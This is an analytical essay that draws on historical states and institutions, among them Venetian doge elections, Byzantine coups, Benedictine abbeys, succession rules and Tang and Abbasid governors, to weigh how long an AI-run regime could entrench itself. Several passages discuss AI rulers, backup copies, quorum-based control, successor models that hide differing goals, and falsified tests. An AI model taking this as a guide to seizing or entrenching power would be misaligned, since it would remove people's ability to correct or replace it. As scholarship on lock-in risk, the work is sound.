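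### Decline without a challenger

An organisation can perform poorly and still keep its position. An old firm that can't adapt loses its customers to younger firms, but governments rarely abolish a regulatory agency or substantially change its structure. Hanson suggests that such agencies may slowly get worse at their work and survive anyway. In *Entrenchit Happens*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that familiar styles of software could dominate for a long time because they are so entrenched, and he expects languages and legal systems to change no faster. An AI regime could likewise become rigid and incompetent without anyone being able to replace it.

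However, an agency can rely on a working state to pay its staff and supply its electricity, and a world government would have no such support. Callard pointed out that her body would eventually fail even if no predator ever caught her. Similarly, a regime without rivals could fall because it could no longer repair its power stations or secure its computers.

The regime might also not notice the problem in time. Hanson observes that armies often perform badly when a war follows a long peace, because nothing has tested them. Realistic exercises would reveal some of this decline if the regime kept holding them. A ruler could let schools or courts deteriorate for centuries and stay in power, but not the systems that produce energy, computing and force.

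### Correcting errors and keeping promises

Hanson's preferred remedy for rot is competition under a few simple rules. Goldstein and Salib make a related case in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that markets and democracy are the best institutions for governing the far future. They compare today's pessimists with Marx, who expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis. Instead wages rose, and democratic governments built welfare states that nobody could have designed in advance.

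Goldstein and Salib argue that democracy corrects errors because citizens can remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies. Voters only need to see that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. The losers accept the result because they expect to have another chance. A democracy can also change its own constitution and voting rules. Goldstein and Salib think error correction will matter more in the far future, when it will be harder to know which policies are right and long-lived dictators could keep bad ones in place for longer.

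Their argument about promises comes from a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In it, a rich elite sets taxes, and the poor can sometimes threaten revolution. Suppose the elite promises to transfer 30 units of income a year, but the threat is real in only one year out of five. The poor expect the elite to pay only in those years, so the promise is worth an average of 6 units a year to them. If they could expect 20 a year from a revolution, they would revolt, although both sides would prefer 30 paid reliably. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem because the median voter then sets taxes even in years without a threat, and the elite can't easily take the vote away.

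This optimism rests on a short record, since industrial democracies have existed for only about two centuries. Some also failed to correct their errors in time, such as Germany's Weimar Republic, which lasted only fourteen years.

Goldstein and Salib claim that liberal institutions produce better outcomes, not that regimes without them break up. But their arguments imply, though they do not say so, one weakness of an AI regime with neither markets nor elections: its mistakes would last until the ruler chose to correct them. AI advisers could report a failing policy, but nobody could remove a ruler who ignored them. Most bad policies would hurt the population without endangering the regime, so this weakness would shorten the regime's life only when a mistake loosened its hold on power. Over thousands of years, even a rare mistake of that kind would have many chances to occur.

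The other weakness is that the regime could not reliably buy off anyone who could threaten it. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI agents might have goals of their own and want a share of the wealth, as the poor do in the model. Perfectly loyal agents would need no such bargain, but less loyal ones would find any promise harder to believe because the ruler could reset them. Once the danger had passed, the ruler could break the promise and erase their memory of it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that groups with different values could strike a deal and give AI systems goals that reflect it. A ruler could make such a deal with the agents, but they would have reason to trust it only if the ruler could no longer rewrite those goals, and then the ruler could not undo value drift either.

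## The longest-lived polities and institutions

Hanson expects large systems to decay, yet Venice lasted for more than a thousand years and the Catholic Church has lasted almost twice as long. Good institutions may have prevented decay in these cases, but luck could also explain them, because a few states would last a very long time even if every state faced the same risk.

### How long the luckiest state should last

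Take Arbesman's 41 empires, with their constant hazard and mean life of 220 years, and measure each one's life from its own founding. While all 41 survive, the expected wait until one ends is 220/41 years, or a little over five. The next wait is 220/40 years, and so on, until the last survivor continues alone for another 220 years on average. The longest life should therefore be about

220 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/41) ≈ 947 years.

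Elam is the longest-lived empire in the data, at 1,000 years, though that figure is doubtful. The chance that at least one of the 41 empires would last that long is about 35%, so a single thousand-year empire doesn't need a special explanation.

The larger sample gives a similar result. With 168 empires and a mean life of 298 years, about six should pass 1,000 years. The five longest-lived empires that Ciliberti names are the Pandyan dynasty of south India and Elam, at around 2,000 years each, and Rome, Byzantium and Venice, at just over 1,000. Only the first two are surprising, since the chance of two or more empires reaching 2,000 years is about 2%. Their continuity is also questionable, because the Pandyas spent long periods under the rule of the neighbouring Cholas. In Ciliberti's data, Byzantium also counts as one state through all its changes of dynasty, while each Chinese dynasty counts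 separately.

Luck explains less if Scheffer and colleagues are right that an empire's risk of ending rises for its first two centuries. If that risk starts at zero, climbs steadily for 200 years and then stays level, with the same mean life of 298 years, only about two of the 168 empires should reach 1,000 years. Luck would then leave some of the five that did unexplained.

A list of survivors can't show what protected them. If Venice lasted because of its elections, other states with similar elections should also have outlasted states without them, but hardly any state copied Venice closely enough to test this. The mechanisms are still worth examining because they show what a long-lived institution had to guard against.

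### Venice

The doge headed the Venetian republic and served for life. After the assassination of Doge Vitale II Michiel in 1172, a reform transferred the election of the doge from a popular assembly to eleven electors appointed by the Great Council, an assembly of oligarchs. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2019) describes almost a century of further changes, which produced the following procedure in 1268.

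| Round | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 members of the Great Council |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 |
| 3 | Vote | The 9 choose 40 people, each with at least 7 votes |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 |
| 5 | Vote | The 12 choose 25, each with at least 9 votes |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 |
| 7 | Vote | The 9 choose 45, each with at least 7 votes |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 |
| 9 | Vote | The 11 choose 41, each with at least 9 votes |
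| 10 | Vote | The 41 elect the doge with at least 25 votes |

No family could have two members on the same committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote. Guards kept the electors in a palace wing with boarded-up windows until they had chosen a doge. In the fourteenth century the process took four days on average.

The lots made bribery difficult because nobody could predict who would sit on the last committee. The votes still gave popular candidates the best chance. In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) modelled the procedure for an electorate split into two factions. Under simple majority voting, a faction with 60% of the voters always wins. By their formula, it would win only about two-thirds of the time in Venice, and an attacker would have to corrupt about 90% of a large electorate to be almost certain of victory. The disadvantage is that a faction with 20%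 of the voters, which could never win a majority vote, would win about 7% of the time.

The high thresholds also forced rivals to bargain. When neither faction had seven votes on a committee of nine, either could block the election until the other offered it something. In an electorate of 480, a minority of 138 was more likely than not to be able to block the election in this way at some stage. The losers therefore had a reason to stay within the system. Mowbray and Gollmann also suggest that the length and complexity of the ritual may have worked as "security theatre".

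Once in office, the doge had to work with six councillors, a senate and the Council of Ten, and Fordham University's history sourcebook describes him as having "little real power". He paid state expenses with his own money. *Moral Collapse and State Failure* (Blanton, Feinman and colleagues, 2020) adds that he and his family could not trade or have any official connection with the papacy, and that the councils could impeach him. Electors seem to have preferred old men as a further precaution. The 75 doges elected under the rules of 1268 served an average of 6.85 years, compared with 11.35 for the 43 before them.

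The 43 reigns before the procedure was adopted add up to nearly five centuries, so it cannot explain why Venice survived the first half of its history. The procedure then remained in use for 529 years, but at the average hazard in Ciliberti's sample, about one state in six would last that long anyway. Venice was also protected by a lagoon, and its rich trade paid for a fleet.

The checks on the doge eventually failed. In the 1620s the sons of Doge Giovanni Corner engaged in forbidden business, and one illegally accepted a bishopric. A relative tried to murder one of the doge's critics. Blanton and colleagues report that the Council of Ten did little, and that the Great Council soon gave the Ten more power. The republic still lasted until 1797, when it surrendered to Napoleon. By then much of its trade had moved to the Atlantic.

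### Thrones that outlasted their occupants

Byzantium, the eastern half of the Roman Empire, had no comparable way of preventing fights over the throne. Dumbarton Oaks' *Rulers of Byzantium* lists 88 emperors and empresses over about a thousand years. Of these, 47 died naturally, two died in battle against foreigners and one retired. Their own subjects killed or deposed the other 38, about one every 26 years.

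These coups usually changed the ruler and left the state intact. Dumbarton Oaks' *Interlopers and Usurpers* explains that Byzantium arguably never developed a theory of hereditary government, and that people considered an emperor fit to rule as long as he could keep power. A general who took Constantinople could therefore become a legitimate emperor and inherit the army and tax system. This probably made seizing the throne more attractive than breaking away with a province.

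But tolerating coups was also dangerous. In 1203 the son of a deposed emperor brought a crusading army to Constantinople to restore his father. When he could not pay what he had promised, the crusaders sacked the city in 1204 and took it for themselves. Several Greek states divided much of the remaining territory, and one of them retook the capital in 1261. Calling Byzantium a single thousand-year state means treating those 57 years as an interruption.

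The Japanese imperial house survived by giving up power. Its traditional list of emperors begins in 660 BC, but the early names are legendary, and historians can trace the line with reasonable confidence only from about the sixth century AD. From the ninth century, regents from the Fujiwara family often governed in the emperor's name. Military rulers called shoguns later took over, and the last of these, from the Tokugawa family, ruled until 1868.

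A new strongman in Japan had little to gain by abolishing a throne that did not threaten him, and appointment by the emperor made his rule look lawful. When Emperor Go-Daigo tried to govern for himself in the 1330s, his leading general turned against him, and two rival imperial courts existed for nearly sixty years. The American-led occupation after 1945 also kept the emperor, and the constitution of 1947 made him a symbol of the state with no power to govern.

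### Institutions without heirs

The Catholic Church reduced the risk of hereditary rule by forbidding its clergy to have legitimate heirs. Councils in 1123 and 1139 declared priests' marriages invalid, which made it harder for a bishop to pass his office and the Church's land to a son. Families still found ways around the rule, and many popes promoted their nephews.

A decree of 1059 gave cardinals the leading role in papal elections. Since 1179 a pope has normally needed two-thirds of their votes, a requirement Molinari cites as one of the earliest supermajority rules short of unanimity. A pope appoints cardinals, but they choose his successor after he dies or resigns, so he can influence the choice but not control it.

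This procedure did not always produce one undisputed pope. In 1378 the cardinals elected Urban VI, rejected him within months and elected a rival. By 1409 there were three claimants. The cardinals could not settle the dispute on their own, and the Church survived because people outside their college had enough authority to end it, which a general council of the Church did in 1417 with the support of several kings.

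Benedictine abbeys provide better evidence about governance, because researchers have studied the ones that closed as well as the survivors. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) used historical chronicles to trace all 133 men's abbeys that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. They lasted a mean of 604 years. When the researchers ignored the period before AD 1000, excluded temporary closures and counted reopened abbeys as new ones, they got 150 foundations with a mean life of 463 years.

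About 26% of the abbeys ended because of agency problems, meaning failures to keep abbots and monks to the abbey's purpose. Half of these cases involved mismanagement, such as poor discipline or insolvency. In the rest, the monks lost control of the abbey, sometimes in a hostile takeover, or it became a collegiate church, where members could own private property. Outside forces, mainly the Reformation and governments' later seizure of Church property, closed 53%. Another 4% closed voluntarily, and 17% were still open.

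Forty abbeys failed through bad governance over about 69,000 abbey-years (150 × 463), or roughly one for every 1,700 years of operation. If nothing else could have closed them and that rate had stayed constant, their mean life would have been about 1,700 years. However, the causes were not fully separate. Rost and colleagues acknowledge that an abbey's wealth or bad reputation may have encouraged governments to close it.

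They attribute the low failure rate to careful selection and several layers of control. A candidate first lives in the abbey for a few months, then spends a year as a novice and three more under temporary vows. The monks vote on whether to admit him and elect the abbot. These internal controls fail if the abbot and the monks enrich themselves together, so monks from other abbeys make regular inspections, called visitations.

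The study has no comparison group of similarly wealthy religious houses with different rules, so it cannot show how much this system contributed. Rost and colleagues find it encouraging that no abbey failed through agency problems between 1862 and 2008, but this is weak evidence of improvement. Only about 25 abbeys were still open in 2008, and at the earlier rate that many would have had only about two such failures in 146 years.

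### Well-governed states

Blanton and colleagues tested more directly whether good government prolongs a regime. They scored 30 premodern states on public services, administration and limits on rulers, and measured how long each regime's main policies lasted. The average was 166 years for the better-governed states and 152 for the more authoritarian ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The authoritarian states had more tax revolts, violent factional disputes and succession crises, but these did not measurably reduce how long the regimes lasted.

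In the 19 cases that Blanton and colleagues classed as major or minor collapses, the better-governed states tended to have major ones, in which population, farming and the economy all declined severely. They suggest that roads, markets and public services had tied people in these states more closely together, so more broke down when the government failed.

They also argue that such states depended on trust, because their revenue came mainly from taxpayers who expected something in return. When the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb abandoned religious neutrality and taxed Hindus more heavily than Muslims, he alienated much of the population that supported the empire. This explanation relies on four case histories, and conquest or economic change also contributed to some of those collapses.

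On this theory, an AI regime that did not need its citizens' taxes or labour could mistreat them without losing revenue. That would remove one cause of collapse, but the authoritarian states, which also depended less on willing taxpayers, lasted no longer than the others. And if AI systems ran the whole economy, their failure could cause a severe collapse like those Blanton and colleagues found in closely connected states.

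### What survived in each case

Calling a polity or institution long-lived can mean that a name or office survived, that an organisation kept working, that the same group stayed in charge, or that people kept pursuing the same values.

| Case | Name or office | Organisation | Ruling group | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | Over 1,000 years | Same electoral procedure for 529 years | Largely the same families | Commitment to the founding rules weakened after about 1600 |
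| Byzantium | About 1,000 years | Broken in 1204, then restored | Changed often | Remained a Christian monarchy |
| Japanese imperial house | About 1,500 years | The court survived, but governments changed | One family on the throne, others in power | The emperor's role changed greatly |
| Catholic Church | Nearly 2,000 years | Cardinals have led papal elections since 1059 | Renewed by appointment | Core creed kept, some teachings changed |
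| Benedictine abbeys | 463 years on average | Similar offices for about 1,000 years | Renewed by admission | Monks returned to Benedict's rule after lapses |

Venice is the clearest case of a ruling group that lasted. Mowbray and Gollmann found that 70 of the 75 doges elected after 1268 came from families that already sat on the Great Council in 1297. The Catholic Church shows that an organisation can outlast some of its own positions. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the claim that everyone is free to adopt whatever religion they judge to be true, and in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared a right to religious freedom. Catholics still disagree about whether this was a reversal.

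The survival of values matters most for lock-in, and the abbeys are the best example of it here. They had a written rule and members who had chosen to live by it. Even so, Benedictines disagreed over the centuries about how much private property a monk could have, and about 6% of the foundations became collegiate churches.

### What an AI regime could copy

An AI regime could adopt several of these practices without sharing power. It could put each new system through a long probation, as the abbeys do with novices, and judge it against a fixed written rule. It would not need celibacy, because its agents would have no children to favour. It could draw lots to decide which AI instance (a single running copy of a model) inspects which, so that a corrupt official could not know in advance which instance to influence. It could also keep a human figurehead, as the shoguns kept the emperor.

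Drawing lots protects an electorate only if its members differ. Mowbray and Gollmann proposed the Venetian method for groups of computers that choose a leader, because an attacker who finds a common security flaw might control most of them but not all. If every voter were a copy of one model with the same flaw, every draw would select flawed voters and the procedure would achieve nothing. A regime could use models built differently by different teams, but those differences might also cause disagreements between the models.

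Other safeguards need people whom the ruler does not control. Visitations work because the inspectors belong to another abbey, and the general council could end the papal schism because it did not owe its authority to any one claimant. An AI regime with a single chain of command would have no such outsiders. It could appoint AI systems as judges, but a ruler able to retrain them could dictate their findings. Formal independence may not be enough either. When the Ten failed to act against Doge Corner, Venetians suspected them of protecting a man of their own class.

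## Succession and the ruler who does not die

Venice could replace a doge without a war because its leading families had agreed in advance how to choose the next one. Few empires had a rule that everyone with an army would respect. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes successions in Europe between 1000 and 1800 as violent moments, marked by civil wars and wars between states. An AI ruler would never die of old age, which might spare its regime this danger, but how much the regime would gain depends on what a ruler's death does to a state.

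### How a death can divide a state

When Alexander the Great died in 323 BC, his heirs were a half-brother whom his officers thought unfit to rule and a son not yet born. The generals made both kings and divided the provinces among themselves. Each general then had an army and a territory to tax, and neither king could dismiss him. The regent, Perdiccas, tried to enforce the kings' authority, but his officers murdered him within about three years. Rivals later killed both kings. After some forty years of war, three large kingdoms remained, centred on Macedonia, Egypt and Syria.

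Frankish custom gave each of a ruler's legitimate sons a share of the realm. Charlemagne's empire passed undivided to his son Louis the Pious in 814 only because Louis had outlived the other chosen heirs. Louis tried to reserve most of the empire for his eldest son, then reopened the settlement to provide for a son born later, and the older sons rebelled. After Louis died in 840, his three surviving sons fought one another, and in 843 they divided the empire into three kingdoms. Charles the Fat reunited nearly all of it in the 880s, but it broke up for good after his nobles deposed him in 887.

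The Mughal emperors of India had no fixed rule of succession, and any son could claim the throne. When Shah Jahan fell ill in 1657, rumours spread that he was dying or dead. His eldest son, Dara Shikoh, was with him at court, while the other three governed provinces and had armies there. Shah Jahan recovered, but one of the three, Aurangzeb, defeated Dara in 1658, imprisoned their father, and had Dara executed in 1659. The empire stayed whole and later reached its greatest extent under Aurangzeb.

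In all three cases, several men had armies and nobody had an undisputed right to rule. Whether the state broke up depended largely on what they were fighting for. The Mughal princes each wanted the whole empire, so the winner kept it together. The Frankish princes each expected a share, and Alexander's generals found it easier to hold one region than to conquer the rest. The Mughal war also shows that a succession war can begin while the ruler is still alive.

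### The crown-prince problem

Kokkonen and Sundell's *Delivering Stability* (2014) explains why a ruler is in danger whether or not he names an heir. If he names no heir, his supporters can't expect anyone to reward their loyalty after his death. They prepare for a succession struggle while he is alive, and some may stage a coup to get ahead of the others. Naming an heir reassures them, but it creates a rival who gains the throne as soon as the ruler is gone and can build a following in the meantime. In 1952 the political scientist John Herz called this second danger the crown-prince problem.

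*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) gives the recent example of Nursultan Nazarbayev, who handed the presidency of Kazakhstan to a chosen successor in 2019, after 29 years in power, but stayed on as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, the successor forced him out of that post and arrested some of Nazarbayev's powerful allies. Most autocrats avoid naming a successor. Even an expected choice can provoke a revolt. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him.

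The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eases both problems because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is young enough to wait. Suppose a king and his heir will both die at 65. A son 22 years younger can expect to reign for 22 years if he waits, while a brother 10 years younger can expect only 10. In Kokkonen and Sundell's data, the average age gap between monarch and successor is close to 22 years under primogeniture and close to 10 under agnatic seniority, in which the ruler's eldest brother inherits.

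Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 |

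A monarch's risk of deposition at any point in his reign was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election. It was still 63% lower after Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. Twelve of the states changed their succession rule, so Kokkonen and Sundell also compared periods within the same state and found that the risk was 66% lower under primogeniture.

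These effects are large, but some of the difference may have other causes. Kings might have been able to impose primogeniture only once they were already secure, and comparing periods within one state does not rule this out. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a new succession law only if a successor took the throne under it and held it for at least a year, so a state's failed first attempt at primogeniture did not count against primogeniture.

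The evidence that the result is due to sons being willing to wait for the throne is weaker. Monarchs succeeded by a brother were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by a son. But a usurper who overthrows a king usually keeps the king's son off the throne too, so the deposition may be the reason no son succeeded. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) later found that relatives on the whole protected monarchs, although male relatives did so mainly against challengers from outside the family. In *Sons and Lovers*, Wang (2018) used data on more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe to dispute the view that European rulers were exceptionally secure.

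Primogeniture may also have helped states survive. According to Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, it was associated with fewer civil wars over succession, although election and inheritance by brothers (agnatic seniority) more often produced adults ready to lead an army. Of the 19 states in Kokkonen and Sundell's data that always used primogeniture, ten were still independent at the end of the period. Eight of the other nine merged peacefully with another state, mostly because one monarch inherited both. None of the eleven states that always used election or agnatic seniority survived, and foreign enemies conquered nine of them.

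### When modern dictators die

Modern evidence seems to point the other way. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that a dictator's death in office rarely leads to regime change. Their summary of the study, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016), defines a regime as the group in power and its rules for governing. Among 79 autocrats who died naturally in office between 1946 and 2012, the regime was intact one year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, only 43% of regimes were intact after a year.

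An essay by the same two researchers, republished as Madan's *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, gives a higher survival rate. It reports that regimes survived 92% of 79 dictators' deaths between 1946 and 2014, but it sets no time limit on survival.

The comparison with other exits partly reflects differences between the leaders themselves. Those who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways, and their supporters had chosen not to remove them. After the death, those supporters had good reason to agree on a successor who would protect their privileges. A coup or revolt usually happens because a regime is already in trouble.

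The deaths still put regimes at risk. In the 79 cases, 87% of regimes survived the first year and 76% survived five years, so about ten ended in the first year and about nine more over the next four. The risk was 13% in the first year and roughly 3% in each later year. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a ruler's death makes a regime about four times as likely to end that year.

That risk adds up over time. If a regime changed rulers every 16 years and had a 13% chance of collapse each time, it would on average fall at about the eighth succession, after some 120 years. According to Good Authority, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships, which lack a strong party or military, collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of institutionalised ones. With a 6% risk at each succession, the average regime would last about 270 years.

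Five years may also be too short to see the damage. In Ivory Coast, the death of President Félix Houphouët-Boigny in 1993 led to a rise in nationalism, and civil war broke out nine years later.

### Ruler, regime and policy

A regime can survive its ruler and still abandon his policies. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. He notes on Econlib that Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao's death. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he attributes this to revolutions bringing ruthless true believers to power, so that little improves until the founding generation has died.

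Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data partly support him. In *After Putin*, they find that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially if he had ruled for twenty years or more. Since repression usually rises late in a long reign, some of the easing may be a return to normal. And a new ruler can't always change course. Bashar al-Assad began political reforms in Syria after his father died in 2000, but powerful figures from the old regime blocked them.

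| Change of ruler | Regime | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander dies, 323 BC | His generals divided the empire | They dropped his plans for further conquest |
| Aurangzeb deposes Shah Jahan, 1658 | The empire stayed whole | Aurangzeb later abandoned religious neutrality |
| Stalin dies, 1953 | The party stayed in power | Repression eased |
| Colleagues remove Khrushchev, 1964 | The party stayed in power | Repression increased again |
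| Hafez al-Assad dies, 2000 | His son and party stayed in power | Reforms began and then stalled |

The studies mostly do not conflict, because they address different outcomes. Kokkonen and Sundell measured how long rulers kept their thrones, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz measured whether regimes survived, and Caplan wrote about ideology. None measured how often a succession broke up a state's territory, as happened after Alexander's death.

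*AGI and Lock-in* also cites an analysis by the futurist Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which estimates that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. The gain is small, a commenter on Howard's *Forever Leaders* (2024) explains, because dictators usually lose power for reasons other than death. Suppose a ruler has a 6% chance of being removed each year and a 2% chance of dying naturally. His average reign is 1/0.08, or 12.5 years. Without natural death it would be 1/0.06, or 16.7 years, which is about four years longer.

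The most entrenched rulers matter most for lock-in, but an average obscures them. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that half of the personalist leaders since the Cold War who were at least 65 and had ruled for at least twenty years died in office. If death and removal were equally likely each year, abolishing death would double such a ruler's expected remaining time in power. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950.

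Ageing can also lead to a ruler's removal. Shah Jahan's sons moved against him when he fell ill, and Mugabe was in his nineties when the army moved against him. If Sandberg's estimate counts such cases as ordinary removals, it understates how much a ruler would gain from not ageing.

Ending natural death would therefore probably affect policy most, because the same ruler could keep enforcing it. It would do less to help the regime survive, since most regimes already survive a ruler's death, and it might harm a regime whose ruler was ruining it.

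### An heir who would wait for ever

Backup copies would protect an AI ruler from assassins, but a rival could take power without destroying them all. Shah Jahan lived for eight years as a prisoner while the empire obeyed his son. If someone else controlled the army and the power stations, an AI ruler's surviving copies would be just as powerless.

Rulers might also be removed more often. Forethought suggests that AI could speed up technological and social change enough that humans would see a great deal of turmoil in a single year. If the events that topple rulers came ten times as often, the 6% yearly risk in the example above would become 60%, and even an ageless ruler would last less than two years on average.

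An ageless ruler could promise supporters rewards for as long as they lived. Kokkonen and Sundell found that monarchs who came to the throne young were less likely to be deposed, which is some evidence that this matters. But Tullock's solution to the crown-prince problem would fail, because it depends on the heir being willing to wait. An ambitious heir would gain nothing by waiting for a ruler who never died, so he could take power only by removing the ruler.

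The ruler might then decide to have no heir. Kokkonen and Sundell's results suggest that this is safer for a ruler than having an heir of similar age. But it would be worse for the regime, because if the ruler did fall, nobody would have an agreed claim to replace it, as was the case among Alexander's generals when he died.

### Which copy rules

A backup of the ruler could serve as an heir with no separate ambitions, but someone would have to decide when to start it. An official with the power to declare the ruler faulty could use that power to stage a coup. The official might also be able to choose between last week's backup and one from a century ago, and the two could have very different policies. If nobody could declare the ruler faulty, a faulty ruler would stay in office.

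A broken connection could produce two rulers. If a cable fails, the backup site may wrongly register the main site as lost and start its own copy of the ruler, leaving two copies giving orders. Engineers prevent this in ordinary computer systems by requiring a majority. With five sites, a copy may rule only if it can reach at least three, counting its own. Two separate groups can't both have three sites, so there is never more than one ruler. However, if three sites are destroyed, the remaining two can't install a ruler.

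This works much as primogeniture did, by identifying one ruler without asking who would be best. It has the same weakness, because it works only if the people or machines that control the weapons abide by the result.

### Replacing the ruler with a better one

Keeping one model in office forever would avoid succession, but a regime with rivals would probably have to replace an outdated model with a better one. Even if both models have the same name, this is a succession, because someone has to choose the new model, the army and administration have to transfer their obedience to it, and for a time there are two possible rulers. The regime would also want to test the new model by giving it real responsibilities, which could give it the means to take over early. A human crown prince has the same opportunity but, unlike the new model, is not necessarily more capable than the ruler he would replace.

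Suppose a regime replaced its ruling model every ten years. It would go through 100 replacements in 1,000 years, so to have an even chance of lasting that long, its risk of collapse at each one could be no more than about 0.7%. Institutionalised dictatorships had a 6% risk when a leader died. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk could be no more than about 1 in 144,000. The requirement would be much easier to meet if replacements stopped at technological maturity, when nobody could build a better model.

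One reply is that a ruler has nothing to fear from a successor with the same goals. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, police and army with the copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone.

That depends on what Stalin wanted. If he cared only that his programme continued, it would not matter which copy was in charge. If he wanted supreme power for himself, each copy would want the same and would have a reason to overthrow the others. The reply therefore works better for an AI system trained to care about results than for a human dictator who wants to stay in office.

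Even a ruler that did not care about its own position would need to be confident that its successor shared its goals, and a successor with different goals would try to hide them. Suppose that keeping the old ruler is worth 1, a better ruler with the same goals is worth 1 + g, and one with different goals is worth 0. If q is the probability that the goals match, the old ruler should step down only if q(1 + g) is greater than 1. This requires q to be above about 91% for a successor that would govern 10% better, but only above 50% for one that would govern twice as well. A regime falling behind its rivals would therefore have reason to accept a successor it had not fully checked.

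Even if the old and new models shared the same goals, human generals or officials who owed their positions to the old model might resist the new one, as Syria's old guard resisted Assad's reforms. Loyal AI subordinates would have no careers to protect, but they would still need to know which model to obey during the handover. If a ruler were willing to step down for a better successor, a rival who could falsify the test results might take power without a fight, a weakness few human dictators share.

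## Provincial governors who broke away

Alexander's generals could divide his empire because each already had a province to tax and an army to command. A governor with both can break away while the ruler is still alive. Most rulers of large states knew this danger but appointed such governors anyway, because they could hardly govern distant provinces any other way.

### Why distance creates governors

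Before the telegraph, news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. When the Taiping rebels captured the Chinese city of Wuchang in 1853, the news took 8 days to reach Beijing, about 1,000 kilometres away. Even the most urgent report took 10 days to travel between Beijing and Shanghai, according to *Size and Dynastic Decline* by the economist Tuan-Hwee Sng (2011). An official in Shanghai who asked Beijing for orders would have waited about 20 days for a reply, and reinforcements moved much more slowly than couriers.

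When raiders crossed a distant frontier, the governor there had to be free to fight them without first asking the capital. He needed soldiers all year round, and he needed local taxes to feed them because hauling grain across the country was so expensive. These powers also let him defy the capital, because he could pay his troops without its help and pass off disobedience as a response to local conditions.

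### The Tang military governors

China's Tang dynasty (618–907) at first kept its frontier commanders weak. They served short terms and held one command each, and the most successful could return to the capital as chief ministers. Many of their soldiers were farmers who served in rotation, so few stayed with one general for long. But part-time soldiers could not hold long frontiers against Tibetans, Turks and Khitans. In the early eighth century, the court set up permanent commands under military governors and filled them with professional soldiers. By 742 there were ten frontier commands with about 490,000 men, and few good troops remained near the capital.

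The old limits then disappeared one by one. Governors stayed for a decade or more and took charge of their armies' supplies and farms. The chief minister, Li Linfu, favoured generals of foreign descent, supposedly because they lacked the education and connections to compete for his own post. One of them, An Lushan, received a command in the north-east in 742, a second in 744 and a third in 751. The three commands together had about 180,000 men, more than a third of all frontier troops.

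Li's successor kept accusing An of planning a revolt, and An could not expect much protection once the ageing emperor who favoured him died. In December 755 he marched south. He took Luoyang, the second capital, within about a month, and his forces took the main capital, Chang'an, the following summer. His son had him murdered in 757, but the war continued until 763.

The court was too exhausted to destroy the last rebel generals, so it ended the rebellion by pardoning them and making them governors of the land they held in Hebei, in the north-east. They kept the taxes, appointed their own officials and expected their sons to succeed them. When one of them died in 781, Emperor Dezong refused to appoint the son. Several governors rebelled, and troops on their way to fight them mutinied and drove the emperor from his capital. In 784 he pardoned most of the rebels. His grandson Xianzong had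 subdued nearly all the provinces by 820, but Hebei broke away again within two years.

The Tang dynasty lasted another 144 years after the settlement of 763, largely because the southern provinces kept sending taxes. It lost most of that revenue too after the Huang Chao rebellion of 875–884, when commanders across the country seized whatever territory they could hold. In 907 one of them deposed the last emperor, and China was divided between a series of short-lived dynasties in the north and about ten smaller kingdoms.

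### The Abbasid provinces

The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled from Iraq, lost some provinces on terms that looked attractive at the time. In 800 Caliph Harun al-Rashid granted Ifriqiya, roughly modern Tunisia, to Ibrahim ibn al-Aghlab. By the chroniclers' figures, Egypt had been subsidising the province with 100,000 dinars a year. Ibrahim gave up the subsidy and promised to pay the caliph 40,000 a year, which made the treasury 140,000 dinars a year better off. His family ruled the province until 909.

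In 821 Caliph al-Ma'mun made Tahir, the general who had won him a civil war, governor of Khurasan in the north-east. Tahir reportedly dropped the caliph's name from the Friday prayers the next year and died almost immediately. The caliph still appointed Tahir's son, and the family governed Khurasan for about fifty years. They kept sending revenue, so the caliphs had little reason to risk a war to replace them.

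As a safeguard against breakaway governors in Egypt, one official commanded the troops while another collected the taxes and answered separately to the court. Ahmad ibn Tulun arrived as governor in 868, in a decade when palace guards in Iraq were killing and replacing caliphs. Within a few years he had the tax collector removed, took over the revenue and used it to build his own army. He occupied Syria in 878. The caliph's forces recovered Egypt in 905, but from 935 another governor made himself nearly independent there.

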